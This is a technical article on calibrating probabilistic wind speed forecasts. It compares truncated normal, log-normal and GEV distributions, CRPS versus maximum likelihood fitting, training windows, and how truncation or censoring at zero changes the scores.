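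$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\frac{\sigma}{p^2}\left[z\,p\,\bigl(2\Phi(z)+p-2\bigr)+2\varphi(z)\,p-\frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt2\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right].$$

This is the version in *Probabilistic wind speed forecasting on a grid*. The preprint by Baran and Lerch has a misprint in the term with $\varphi$, where the variable of integration stands in place of the observation. For the log-normal, with $\omega=(\log y-\mu)/\sigma$,

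$$\mathrm{CRPS}=y\,\bigl(2\Phi(\omega)-1\bigr)-2e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}\left[\Phi(\omega-\sigma)+\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt2}\right)-1\right].$$

*Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2017) gives the same expression, and the accompanying software computes the CRPS for the truncated normal, the log-normal and the GEV. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir derived the GEV formula, which involves the incomplete gamma function, and Baran and colleagues extended it to the truncated GEV. Both formulas need a separate expression for $\xi=0$. For a GEV censored at zero, Scheuerer avoided a separate expression by interpolating between the scores at a small negative and a small positive $\xi$.

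The two methods differ mainly in how they treat outcomes that were unlikely under the forecast. As an example, we can score the truncated normal and log-normal forecasts from the first ensemble, both with mean 8 and standard deviation 2, against three possible outcomes.

| Observed (m/s) | CRPS, truncated normal | CRPS, log-normal | Log score, truncated normal | Log score, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
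| 8 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 1.61 | 1.60 |
| 12 | 2.91 | 2.99 | 3.61 | 3.57 |
| 16 | 6.87 | 6.90 | 9.61 | 6.61 |

Far from the centre of the forecast, the CRPS rises by about 1 m/s for each extra 1 m/s of error, whatever the family, while the logarithmic score of the truncated normal rises with the square of the error. A few unexpected gales in the training data will therefore widen a truncated normal fitted by maximum likelihood much more than one fitted by minimum CRPS. The log-normal has more density in its upper tail, so the same gales affect its maximum likelihood fit less.

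*Mixture EMOS model for calibrating ensemble forecasts of wind speed* (2015) notes that minimum CRPS and maximum likelihood estimation are both consistent, so with enough data their estimates approach the same coefficients if the distribution family is correct. Maximum likelihood takes less computation when the CRPS has no simple formula. For this kind of reason, *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2016) fits the single-family wind models by minimum CRPS and a mixture by maximum likelihood.

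### Why the GEV is harder to fit

Lerch and Thorarinsdottir fitted the truncated normal by minimum CRPS but the GEV by maximum likelihood, although an exact formula for the GEV's CRPS already existed. On their data, maximum likelihood was more parsimonious and numerically more stable.

Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir fitted a GEV to the Valkenburg gusts by maximum likelihood and by minimising the CRPS, and mapped how each score changed as they moved the parameters away from the best values. The CRPS changed less with $\xi$ than the likelihood did. It also changed little when one parameter went up and another went down, so quite different combinations had nearly the same score. As they added predictors, the standard search algorithms became unstable, so they switched to simulated annealing, a slower method that makes random moves and is less likely to get stuck in a local optimum.

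The resulting forecasts were nevertheless very similar. With the best set of predictors, the mean CRPS was 0.79 m/s for the minimum CRPS fit and 0.80 m/s for maximum likelihood, and the mean logarithmic scores were 1.72 and 1.71, so each method did slightly better on the criterion it optimised. The minimum CRPS forecasts were somewhat sharper, with an average standard deviation of 1.43 m/s against 1.51 m/s.

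Baran and colleagues estimated the parameters of the truncated GEV by minimising the CRPS. In their three short-range tests they kept $\xi$ between −0.278 and 1/3 to ensure a finite mean and positive skewness. The skewness of a GEV changes sign at the lower limit. A finite mean requires only $\xi < 1$, and Scheuerer allowed his rainfall model the range from −0.278 to 1. Baran and colleagues probably chose 1/3 because a GEV has a finite third moment, and so a finite skewness, only when $\xi$ is below that value. The limits seem to make little difference in practice, since the unconstrained maximum likelihood estimates for the ordinary GEV also fell inside them.

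In those short-range tests, the ordinary GEV was still fitted by maximum likelihood, while the truncated GEV was fitted by minimum CRPS. A small advantage in mean CRPS for the truncated GEV could therefore come partly from the fitting method. In their fourth test, on ECMWF forecasts for 1,059 stations in Europe and Asia, Baran and colleagues fitted both models by minimum CRPS.

### Which past days, and which stations

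Most studies re-estimate the coefficients every day from a rolling window of recent days. A shorter window adapts faster when the season or the weather model changes but gives noisier estimates. Lerch and Thorarinsdottir used a 30-day window, and their scores changed by less than 1% when they tried windows from 20 to 50 days. Baran and Lerch used 30 days for the Pacific Northwest, 20 for Germany and 43 for Hungary.

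The right length for the training period depends on how many stations contribute. A pooled fit, also called regional or global, estimates one set of coefficients from all stations together. With 228 German stations, 30 days give up to 6,840 pairs of forecast and observation, though these carry less information than 6,840 independent pairs because neighbouring stations share the same weather. A local fit uses only a station's own history, so 30 days give 30 pairs.

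Local fits usually forecast better because the errors differ so much from place to place. On the Zugspitze, Germany's highest mountain, the weather model smooths out the terrain and persistently forecasts too little wind, and coefficients shared with the lowlands cannot correct this. Baran and colleagues considered the area covered by the 1,059 stations too large for a pooled fit, so they fitted each station separately, with windows of 100 days.

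There are compromises between the two. *Statistical post-processing of dual-resolution ensemble forecasts* (2018) groups stations with similar climates and similar forecast errors, and pools the data within each group. In *Probabilistic wind speed forecasting on a grid*, Scheuerer and Möller had 20 distinguishable members, so a full model would have needed 23 coefficients at every station. They split the work instead. At each station $s$ they first fitted a bias correction, $a_s$ and $b_s$, and a constant error variance $\tau_s^2$. They then held these fixed and estimated the rest from all stations together:

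$$\mu_s=a_s+b_s(w_1f_{s1}+\dots+w_{20}f_{s,20}),\qquad \sigma_s^2=c\,\tau_s^2+d\,S_s^2 ,$$

where the weights $w_k$ add up to one. With this method the best window was about 70 days. For truncated normal forecasts of the midday wind, the mean CRPS fell from 0.693 m/s with 30 days to 0.680 with 70. The second stage, which added both the unequal weights and the ensemble variance, lowered it only from 0.684 to 0.680. The ensemble variance thus seems to add little to the truncated normal too, once each station has its own error variance.

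Fitted coefficients can be erratic even when data from many stations are pooled. Scheuerer fitted his rainfall model to 30 days of data from all the German rain gauges, and some of its coefficients still jumped unrealistically from day to day. He then started each day's search from the previous day's coefficients and stopped it after one step. This made the coefficients much smoother and slightly improved the forecasts, even though it left the fit to the training data incomplete.

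### When the estimates are themselves uncertain

Forecasters usually put the estimated coefficients into the link functions and treat them as the true values. The resulting forecast accounts for uncertainty in the weather but not in the coefficients, so it tends to be too narrow.

Gaetan and colleagues measured the effect in simulations with ten ensemble members and only 25 training days, a hard case with 13 coefficients to estimate. The observations came from the same family as the fitted model, leaving no other source of error. With maximum likelihood fitting, the wind stayed below the stated 90% limit only 75% of the time for the truncated normal and 74% for the log-normal. Minimum CRPS did slightly worse in both cases.

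Their correction uses the parametric bootstrap, which means simulating new data from the fitted model:

1. Fit the model to the training data.
2. Generate many artificial training sets from the fitted model (200 in their simulations) and refit the model to each.
3. For each refitted model, find its 90% limit and calculate how likely the original fitted model makes a value below that limit.
4. Average these probabilities, and repeat for every level, not only 90%.

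If the average for the 90% limit is 75%, the corrected distribution gives a cumulative probability of 75% at the point where the uncorrected one gave 90%, so the corrected 90% limit lies further out. In the simulations, the correction raised the coverage of the 90% limit to 90% for the truncated normal and 89% for the log-normal.

Real wind forecasts from the ECMWF ensemble need fewer coefficients because the members share one weight. Gaetan and colleagues reported results for two German stations, again using 25-day windows and maximum likelihood. The table gives the percentage of days on which the wind stayed below the stated limit.

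| Family and station | 90% limit, before | 90% limit, after | 99% limit, before | 99% limit, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal, inland | 87.8 | 90.6 | 98.1 | 99.2 |
| GEV, inland | 86.5 | 90.3 | 95.9 | 97.9 |
| Truncated normal, northern | 86.6 | 90.1 | 96.2 | 98.4 |

The shortfall is smaller than in the simulations, but it matters for warnings. At the inland station, the wind exceeded the GEV's 99% limit on 4.1% of days instead of 1%, and the correction only halved the excess rate. The GEV has one more coefficient than the log-normal, the shape, and 25 days of data provide very little information about it.

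A Bayesian forecast deals with the same problem by averaging the distribution over all plausible parameter values. The average of several GEVs is generally not a GEV. When Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir used this averaging for the Valkenburg gusts, the mean CRPS was 0.79 m/s, the same as for the minimum CRPS fit, presumably because they had years of data to estimate a dozen or so parameters.

The bootstrap correction cannot correct for a badly chosen family, because it draws its artificial data from that same family. At the inland station, Gaetan and colleagues also tried the truncated normal, which fitted so poorly that they reported no corrected results for it.

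## What each distribution does near zero

The density of a truncated normal at zero is $\varphi(\mu/\sigma)/(\sigma\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma))$, which is always positive. If $\mu$ is positive, the density rises to a peak at $\mu$. If $\mu$ is zero or negative, the density is highest at zero and falls as wind speed increases, so near-calm is more likely under the forecast than any other wind speed.

The log-normal density falls to zero as the wind speed $y$ does. It falls faster than any power of $y$ because its logarithm contains the term $-(\log y-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)$, which eventually outweighs any multiple of $\log y$. Unless $\sigma$ is large, a log-normal forecast gives near-calm conditions an extremely low probability.

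The GEV curve usually continues smoothly below zero. For a positive $\xi$, its lower bound $\mu-\sigma/\xi$ can lie on either side of zero. With $\mu=7.08$, $\sigma=1.34$ and $\xi=0.1$, as in the earlier example, the bound is −6.3 m/s. If $\xi$ were 0.3, the bound would be +2.6 m/s, and the forecast would give any lighter wind zero probability.

### A calm day

Suppose the forecast for a calm day has a mean of 2 m/s and a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s, and a user wants the chance that the wind stays below 0.5 m/s.

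For the truncated normal, the ratio of standard deviation to mean depends only on $a=\mu/\sigma$. It has to be 0.75 here, and a numerical search gives $a=0.0465$. Then $\lambda=0.7685$, so $\sigma=2/(a+\lambda)=2.45$ and $\mu=a\sigma=0.11$. The chance is

$$\frac{\Phi\bigl(\tfrac{0.5-0.11}{2.45}\bigr)-\Phi(-0.0465)}{\Phi(0.0465)}=\frac{0.5625-0.4815}{0.5185}\approx0.156 .$$

For the log-normal, $\sigma=\sqrt{\log(1+2.25/4)}=0.668$ and $\mu=\log(2/\sqrt{1.5625})=\log1.6=0.470$. The chance is $\Phi\bigl((\log0.5-0.470)/0.668\bigr)=\Phi(-1.74)\approx0.041$.

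For the GEV with $\xi=0.1$, the variance formula gives $\sigma=0.1\times1.5/\sqrt{\Gamma(0.8)-\Gamma(0.9)^2}=1.005$, and the mean formula gives $\mu=2-10.05\times0.0686=1.31$. Therefore

$$G(0.5)=\exp\bigl(-0.9194^{-10}\bigr)=e^{-2.317}\approx0.099,\qquad G(0)=\exp\bigl(-0.8697^{-10}\bigr)=e^{-4.04}\approx0.018 .$$

Of the GEV's 10%, 1.8 percentage points lie below zero. The probability below zero is usually smaller in practice, and cutting the distribution at zero removes it. The same calculation for other limits gives the following probabilities, in per cent.

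| Wind speed below | Truncated normal | Log-normal | GEV, ξ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 m/s | 3.1 | 0.002 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 m/s | 15.6 | 4.1 | 9.9 |
| 1.03 m/s (two knots) | 31.6 | 25.5 | 26.5 |

The three forecasts disagree by a factor of almost four at 0.5 m/s but are fairly close by two knots (1.03 m/s). Observations often cannot settle the disagreement. In the Pacific Northwest data used by *Ensemble model output statistics for wind vectors* (2012), every speed below two knots appears as zero, so the data don't show how speeds were distributed below that. These zeros make up about 14% of the 2008 test observations. To score forecasts of wind speed, the study replaced each zero with a random number between 0 and 1.03 m/s.

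The treatment of zeros matters most for the logarithmic score. If the observed speed on the calm day is 0.1 m/s, the logarithmic score is 1.2 for the truncated normal, 2.2 for the GEV and 6.8 for the log-normal. The CRPS values are much closer, at 1.08, 1.14 and 1.17 m/s respectively. A recorded zero makes the log-normal's logarithmic score infinite. A few near-calm days can therefore distort a log-normal fitted by maximum likelihood. The fit can only accommodate them by increasing $\sigma$, which also makes the upper tail heavier.

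### Wind speed as the length of a vector

A physical argument suggests which shape is right for wind speed, which is the length of a vector with east–west and north–south components. If the density of that vector is smooth and positive near zero, the chance of a speed below a small value $r$ is roughly the density at zero times the area $\pi r^2$, so halving $r$ cuts the chance to about a quarter.

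In the calm-day example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 m/s halves the truncated normal's probability of a wind speed below it, from 15.6% to 7.8%, and cuts the log-normal's to about a fifteenth, from 4.1% to 0.27%. By this argument, the true reduction lies between the two. For a daily maximum, very low values should be rarer still, because every reading that day has to be low, which brings the true reduction closer to the log-normal's.

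*Ensemble model output statistics for wind vectors* applies the vector approach by forecasting both components with a two-dimensional normal distribution, drawing 100 vectors from it and using their lengths as the wind speed forecast. With coefficients fitted station by station, the mean CRPS was 1.07 m/s, against 1.08 m/s for a truncated normal fitted to the speeds directly. With pooled coefficients, the truncated normal scored better, at 1.11 m/s against 1.15 m/s. Any errors the truncated normal makes near zero therefore have little effect on its average score. They can still matter for light winds, where quantile regression did better in the comparison by Kocsis and Baran.

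Transforming the data also changes the behaviour at zero. *Comparison of multivariate post-processing methods using global ECMWF ensemble forecasts* (2022) describes a model that applies the truncated normal to the square root of wind speed. The square root has a positive density at zero, so the chance of a speed below $y$ shrinks only in proportion to $\sqrt y$ as $y$ approaches zero, and the density of the speed itself is infinite at zero. This has almost no effect if the location is well above zero, but on calm days the model gives even more weight to near-calm conditions than the ordinary truncated normal does.

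### When the forecast itself is close to zero

The log-normal has the opposite problem when the forecast mean is very low. The constant $\beta_0$ in its EMOS variance formula sets a minimum variance, however light the forecast wind. Suppose $v=1$ and the mean is only 0.5 m/s. Then

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\log\Bigl(1+\frac{1}{0.25}\Bigr)}=\sqrt{\log5}\approx1.27,\qquad \mu=\log0.5-\frac{\log5}{2}\approx-1.50 .$$

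The probability of exceeding 5 m/s, ten times the mean, is $1-\Phi\bigl((\log5+1.50)/1.27\bigr)=1-\Phi(2.45)$, or 0.7%. The median is only 0.22 m/s and the skewness is 14, so the distribution is now concentrated near zero with a long right tail.

The chance of a moderate wind seems to depend too little on the forecast, although 0.7% is not absurd in itself, since weather models do make errors. The table shows the chance of wind above 5 m/s when both families receive the same inputs. The left column is the mean of the log-normal and the location of the truncated normal, and the variance input is 1 throughout.

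| Input (m/s) | Log-normal | Truncated normal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.14% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.004% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.0005% |

As the input falls from 2 to 0.5 m/s, the chance under the log-normal only halves, while under the truncated normal it falls by a factor of almost 300. The truncated normal may well be overconfident here, but it responds more to the forecast.

The truncated normal narrows as its location $\mu$ falls towards zero and below, even when its scale $\sigma$ is fixed. With $\sigma=2$ m/s, its standard deviation is 1.88 m/s when $\mu=4$ m/s, 1.21 m/s when $\mu=0$ and 0.89 m/s when $\mu=-2$ m/s. This suits wind speed, whose forecast errors tend to be smaller when the forecast is low.

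The same property limits the truncated normal, since its standard deviation is always less than its mean. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.76 at $\mu=0$, 0.85 at $\mu=-\sigma$ and 0.94 at $\mu=-3\sigma$. It approaches 1 as $\mu$ becomes more negative, because the part of the normal curve above zero becomes close to an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean.

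In the calm-day example, the ratio of standard deviation to mean was 0.75, close to the point where $\mu$ turns negative. Lowering the mean to 1.6 m/s with the same standard deviation would require $\mu\approx-17$ and $\sigma\approx5.7$, which no longer resemble a wind speed and its uncertainty. No truncated normal has the log-normal example's mean of 0.5 m/s and standard deviation of 1 m/s. The truncated normal therefore cannot represent a pattern in which most days with a very light forecast turn out nearly calm and a few turn out breezy.

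### Truncation and censoring

Truncation removes the probability below zero and rescales the rest, whereas censoring moves that probability onto the value zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Messner, Mayr and Zeileis (2015), in *Heteroscedastic Censored and Truncated Regression with crch*, illustrate the difference with an anemometer that needs a minimum wind speed to start turning. The data are censored if the operator records lighter winds as "at or below the minimum", and truncated if the operator leaves them out.

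For a normal distribution with $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=1.5$ m/s, the two methods give different forecasts.

| | Normal | Truncated | Censored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below zero | 9.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly zero | 0 | 0 | 9.1% |
| Between 0 and 0.5 m/s | 6.7% | 7.4% | 6.7% |
| Above 4 m/s | 9.1% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Median (m/s) | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.00 |
| Mean (m/s) | 2.00 | 2.27 | 2.06 |

Truncation at zero multiplies the probability density at every positive wind speed by the same factor, here 1.10, so it also raises the chance of strong wind. Censoring leaves the density at positive speeds unchanged.

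A single formula covers both cases. *Distributional Regression U-Nets for the Postprocessing of Precipitation Ensemble Forecasts* (2024) writes the distribution function for $z\ge0$ as

$$F(z)=L+(1-L)\,F_{\mathrm{TN}}(z),$$

where $F_{\mathrm{TN}}$ is the truncated normal and $L$ is the probability of exactly zero. Setting $L=0$ gives the truncated normal, and $L=\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$ gives the censored one. The model itself estimates $L$ separately, so the chance of a zero need not follow from $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

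Rainfall forecasts need a positive chance of exactly zero because many days are dry. The choice is less obvious for wind. Scheuerer and Möller, in *Probabilistic wind speed forecasting on a grid*, favour truncation because the wind can be very light but is never exactly still. That is reasonable for the wind itself, but a station that reports everything under two knots as zero produces censored data. A truncated forecast then gives no probability to a value that occurs on many days, and anyone scoring it has to handle the zeros, for example by the random replacement described above.

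Censoring a normal distribution at zero never worsens its CRPS when the observation is non-negative. It removes the integral of $F(z)^2$ over negative $z$ from the score and leaves the rest unchanged, whatever the observation. The gain is small, at 0.003 m/s for the distribution in the table.

### The Stateline study and the names

The literature uses the two terms inconsistently, and part of the confusion goes back to a 2004 wind study by Gneiting, Larson and colleagues, *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting at the Stateline Wind Energy Center*. They forecast the hourly average wind speed two hours ahead at Vansycle, a measuring tower next to a large wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington. Weather models were not competitive at that range, so the forecasts used recent readings from Vansycle and two other towers, 39 km to the northwest and 146 km to the west. The wind there mostly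 follows the Columbia River Gorge, and the model had separate coefficients for westerly and easterly winds. The location was a linear function of recent wind speeds, and in the fuller versions the spread was larger when the wind had recently been more variable.

In July 2003, the best version had a mean CRPS of 0.95 m/s, against 1.10 m/s for the best model that used only Vansycle's own record. Over the whole test, from May to November, its 90% intervals were about 18% shorter and still had adequate coverage. A normal shape worked because the forecast errors were roughly normal, even though the long-run distribution of wind speed at Vansycle has two peaks.

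Gneiting and colleagues called their predictive distribution a "cut-off normal". It assigns probability $\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$ to exactly zero, so it is a censored normal. They traced it to the economist James Tobin, whose 1958 method is now called the tobit model. They avoided the logarithmic score partly because it is hard to interpret for a distribution that combines a density with a point mass.

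The choice between censoring and truncation barely affected these forecasts. The fitted $\mu$ was non-negative in 5,134 of 5,136 cases, and the probability at zero was mostly very small. Monthly average wind speeds at Vansycle in 2003 ranged from 6.3 to 9.4 m/s. With a location of 7 m/s and a spread of about 1.6 m/s, which matches the typical width of the intervals, the probability at zero is about one in 200,000.

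The distribution seems to have changed by the time the study appeared as a journal article in 2006. *Powering Up With Space-Time Wind Forecasting* (Hering and Genton, 2010) builds on the published model and describes it as a truncated normal, with matching formulas for the mean and quantiles. Scheuerer and Möller also credit the 2006 article with the CRPS formula for the truncated normal.

The 2010 paper by Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting has "censored" in its title and "tobit" in its abstract, but Messner and colleagues cite its model as an example of truncated regression. The symbol $\mathcal N^0(\mu,\sigma^2)$ is also ambiguous. It denotes the censored "cut-off normal" in the 2004 report and a truncated normal "with a cut-off at zero" in *Probabilistic wind speed forecasting using Bayesian model averaging with truncated normal components* (2013).

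Software can mislead in the same way. In the crch package of Messner and colleagues, setting the lower limit to zero in the main function gives a censored model unless the user also asks for truncation.

A reader can usually tell from a paper's formulas whether its distribution is a truncated or a censored normal. The formula for a truncated normal includes division by $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, and the median is above $\mu$. The formula for a censored normal doesn't include this division, and the median equals $\mu$ whenever $\mu$ is positive.

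## When the GEV gives probability to negative values

Like the normal distribution, the GEV usually extends below zero, and a forecaster can calculate exactly how much probability falls there.

### The formula

Setting $y=0$ in the GEV distribution function gives the probability of a negative value:

$$G(0)=\begin{cases}\exp\!\left\{-\left[1-\xi\,\mu/\sigma\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}, & \xi\neq0,\\[1ex] \exp\!\left\{-\exp(\mu/\sigma)\right\}, & \xi=0.\end{cases}$$

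The probability of a negative value, $G(0)$, depends only on the shape $\xi$ and the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. For $\xi=0$, it is always above zero because $\exp(\mu/\sigma)$ is finite. For $\xi<0$, it is also above zero because the bracket $1+|\xi|\mu/\sigma$ is raised to the positive power $1/|\xi|$, which gives a finite value. For $\xi>0$, the bracket shrinks to zero as $\mu/\sigma$ rises towards $1/\xi$, so its negative power grows without limit and $G(0)$ falls to zero, where it stays for every larger ratio. The GEV therefore gives no probability to negative values exactly when $\xi>0$ and $\mu\ge\sigma/\xi$, that is, when its lowest possible value is at or above zero.

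The table gives the probability of a negative value in per cent.

| μ/σ | ξ = −0.2 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.1 | ξ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8 | 36.8 | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| 0.5 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 18.8 | 17.9 |
| 1 | 8.3 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.009 | under 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.003 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |

The probability of a negative value depends much more on the ratio than on the shape. The ratio is low when the expected wind is light compared with the forecast's uncertainty. For $\xi=0$, the probability is 0.07% if the standard deviation is half the mean, 2% if it is two thirds of the mean, and 13% if the two are equal.

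In the link functions of Lerch and Thorarinsdottir, the scale shrinks along with the ensemble mean, which keeps the ratio fairly high. With the invented coefficients from the earlier example and $\xi=0.1$, the ratio is 5.3 when the ensemble mean is 8 m/s and 2.6 when it is 1 m/s. At 0.5 m/s the ratio is 1.9, and the probability of a negative speed is only 0.02%. At an ensemble mean of zero, the two constants give a ratio of 0.93 and a probability of 7%.

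A forecaster could try to avoid the problem by choosing parameters for which $G(0)$ is exactly zero, but the forecast would then rule out every speed between zero and its lower bound, and the logarithmic score would be infinite if the observed speed fell in that range. *Extending the blended generalized extreme value distribution* (2024) describes a modified GEV designed to remove the hard lower bound, because the bound complicates fitting. *Post-processing of wind gusts from COSMO-REA6* (2025) fixes $\xi$ at zero for hourly gusts, partly for stable estimates and partly to avoid an upper bound. With $\xi = 0$, the GEV always gives some probability to negative gusts, however little.

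### What the tests measured

In three short-range tests, forecasters fitted the GEV by maximum likelihood to data pooled across stations. *Log-normal distribution based EMOS models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting* reports how much probability these forecasts gave to negative wind speeds.

| Forecast | Mean probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| University of Washington ensemble, 12-hour maximum | 0.05% | 4% |
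| ECMWF ensemble, daily maximum in Germany | 0.01% or less | 5% |
| Hungarian ensemble, speed at one time | 0.33% | 9.46% |

Lerch and Thorarinsdottir placed no constraints on the GEV parameters in their German forecasts, and the probability of negative values exceeded 1% in only about one case in a thousand.

Hungary probably has the highest values for two reasons. Its winds are lighter, with a 90th percentile of about 6 m/s compared with 10 m/s in the German data, partly because the Hungarian data are speeds at a single time rather than daily maxima. The fitted shape was also negative in every Hungarian forecast and positive in about 99% of the German ones. A negative shape puts more probability below zero at a given ratio. The University of Washington forecasts also had a negative shape, but the winds were stronger.

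The problem was much larger in the global test by Baran and colleagues, which used 1,059 stations. The table shows the probability, in per cent, of a negative speed at four lead times.

| Days ahead | Mean | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.48 | 7.36 | 14.20 | 32.95 |
| 5 | 2.51 | 7.32 | 13.38 | 29.79 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 7.42 | 13.02 | 27.83 |
| 15 | 2.65 | 7.61 | 13.30 | 27.94 |

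The test had about 1.6 million forecasts at each lead time. If the forecast probabilities had been right, the stations would have recorded about 39,600 negative wind speeds at the one-day lead time alone.

The probability below zero is concentrated in a minority of forecasts. At one day ahead, the tenth of forecasts with the most probability below zero account for at least half of the mean probability. In the top hundredth, the probability is 33% or more, which means that $\mu$ is at most about a tenth of $\sigma$ for any plausible shape. Between 5% and 10% of the forecasts put more than 10% of their probability below zero, so their central 80% intervals start at a negative speed.

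### Why the global test was worse

Baran and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the reasons below are inferences.

Lead time is not the cause, since the mean probability was 2.48% one day ahead and only 2.65% at fifteen days. Light winds probably explain part of the problem but cannot explain all of it, because the 90th percentile of the observations was about 6 m/s, as in Hungary, yet the mean probability was more than seven times Hungary's.

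The fitting also changed in two ways. First, the fits were local, with 100 days of data per station. A pooled fit gives a sheltered valley and an exposed coast the same forecast whenever their ensembles agree. A local fit can capture that the valley's daily maximum is typically, say, 1.5 m/s with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. For $\xi=0$, that forecast gives negative speeds a probability of 2.1%, and would do so on most days. A local fit is also noisier, because it estimates five coefficients from 100 forecast-observation pairs, whereas the pooled German fit had up to 4,560. Some stations may therefore have had poor estimates of the ratio.

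Second, they fitted the GEV by minimum CRPS instead of maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood penalises probability below zero much more heavily. If 6.6% of the probability lies below zero, moving it above zero in proportion to the existing density would multiply the density at every observation by 1.07. Over 100 training days, that makes the data about 900 times as likely, so maximum likelihood strongly favours parameters that put less probability below zero. The CRPS penalty for the same 6.6% is tiny, as the next calculation shows.

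Since the global test changed both things at once, its results cannot show which mattered more.

### Censoring lowers the CRPS for every possible observation

One solution is to censor the GEV at zero, so that zero has probability $G(0)$. Scheuerer did this for rainfall, and *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) uses the same distribution.

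Censoring improves the CRPS of a GEV for the same reason as that of a normal distribution, and the proof works for any distribution function $F$. Take an observation $y\ge0$ and split the integral at zero. The step function $\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}$ is 0 for every negative $z$, so

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{0}F(z)^2\,dz+\int_{0}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2dz .$$

Censoring sets the first integral to zero and leaves the second unchanged, so it lowers the CRPS by the first integral, which does not depend on $y$. Similarly, the formula that Gneiting and colleagues gave in 2004 for the censored normal is the normal's CRPS minus a term that depends only on $\mu$ and $\sigma$. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (Wessel, Ferro and colleagues, 2024) discusses the general equivalence between counting only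 the part of the CRPS integral above a threshold and censoring both the forecast and the observation at that threshold.

For a GEV, substituting $t=-\log G(z)$ turns the reduction into

$$\sigma\int_{t_0}^{\infty}e^{-2t}\,t^{-1-\xi}\,dt,\qquad t_0=-\log G(0).$$

With $\xi=0$ and $\mu=\sigma=1$ m/s, the probability below zero is 6.6% and censoring reduces the CRPS by 0.0007 m/s. The average CRPS of this forecast, if it were correct, would be $\sigma\log2\approx0.69$ m/s, so the reduction is about 0.1%. Even with a third of the probability below zero, the reduction is only about 0.036 m/s when $\sigma$ is 1 m/s. Minimising the CRPS therefore does little to keep a GEV above zero.

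Censoring the GEV changes its mean, any negative quantiles, and the wind speeds simulated from it, which a wind farm operator might use to calculate power.

### Truncation helps one score and can hurt the other

Truncation divides the density at positive speeds by $1-G(0)$, so the logarithmic score falls by $-\log(1-G(0))$ for every observation with positive density. This reduction is 0.07 when 6.6% of the probability lies below zero and 0.40 when 33% does.

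The effect on the CRPS depends on the observation. Write $p=F(0)$ and $F_0$ for the truncated distribution function. For $z\ge0$,

$$F_0(z)=F(z)-\frac{p}{1-p}\bigl(1-F(z)\bigr),\qquad 1-F_0(z)=\frac{1-F(z)}{1-p}.$$

The truncated function is lower than the original at every positive speed. This reduces the penalty below the observation, where the step is at 0, and multiplies it by $1/(1-p)^2$ above the observation, where the step is at 1. If the observation is zero, the whole integral lies above it, so the CRPS of the truncated forecast is $1/(1-p)^2$ times that of the censored forecast.

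The next table shows the CRPS in m/s for the forecast with $\xi=0$ and $\mu=\sigma=1$ m/s.

| Observed (m/s) | GEV | Censored GEV | Truncated GEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.922 | 0.921 | 1.056 |
| 0.5 | 0.545 | 0.544 | 0.617 |
| 1 | 0.323 | 0.322 | 0.344 |
| 1.5 | 0.281 | 0.280 | 0.264 |
| 3 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.918 |

Truncation worsens the score for any observation below about 1.25 m/s, not only those near zero. This threshold is slightly below the GEV's median of 1.37 m/s. The score worsens because truncation moves the forecast upwards, raising the mean from 1.58 to 1.71 m/s.

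Truncating a GEV at zero without changing its parameters alters the forecast greatly when the probability below zero is large. For the 1% of global one-day forecasts with the most probability below zero, it would increase the chance of every range of positive speeds, including gales, by about half or more. A forecaster should therefore re-estimate the parameters for the truncated GEV, as Baran and colleagues did, rather than truncate an existing GEV.

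### Using the GEV only for stronger winds

A third solution is to use a GEV only when the ensemble median is above a threshold, and a truncated normal otherwise. Forecasts with a low ratio $\mu/\sigma$ then rarely use the GEV. Lerch and Thorarinsdottir reduced the probability of negative wind speeds to less than 0.0014% in every German forecast this way.

For the Hungarian data, *Log-normal distribution based EMOS models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting* used the GEV only when the median was at least 5 m/s, which was about 15% of cases. This reduced the mean probability of a negative speed from 0.33% to 0.003% and the highest from 9.46% to 0.15%. The remaining probability is too small to matter for most users.

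The global test did not include this fix, which would be harder to apply there. At a single station with 100 training days, a threshold that assigns 15 to 20% of forecasts to the GEV would leave 15 to 20 days for estimating its five coefficients. The Hungarian data already had too few strong-wind cases to fit the two parts separately, so both used the whole training set.

### Why the untruncated GEV beat the truncated one

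In the global test, the untruncated GEV had a better mean CRPS than the truncated GEV at every lead time, although it gave 2.5% of its probability to negative speeds. Baran and colleagues fitted both by minimum CRPS, so the fitting criterion does not explain the difference.

The calculations above suggest an explanation. An untruncated GEV has almost the same CRPS as a GEV censored at zero, because the two scores differ only by the small integral of $F^2$. Comparing the untruncated and truncated GEVs was therefore close to comparing censoring with truncation. A censored GEV can give near-calm a substantial probability by placing probability on zero, whereas the truncated GEV has to spread that probability over positive speeds.

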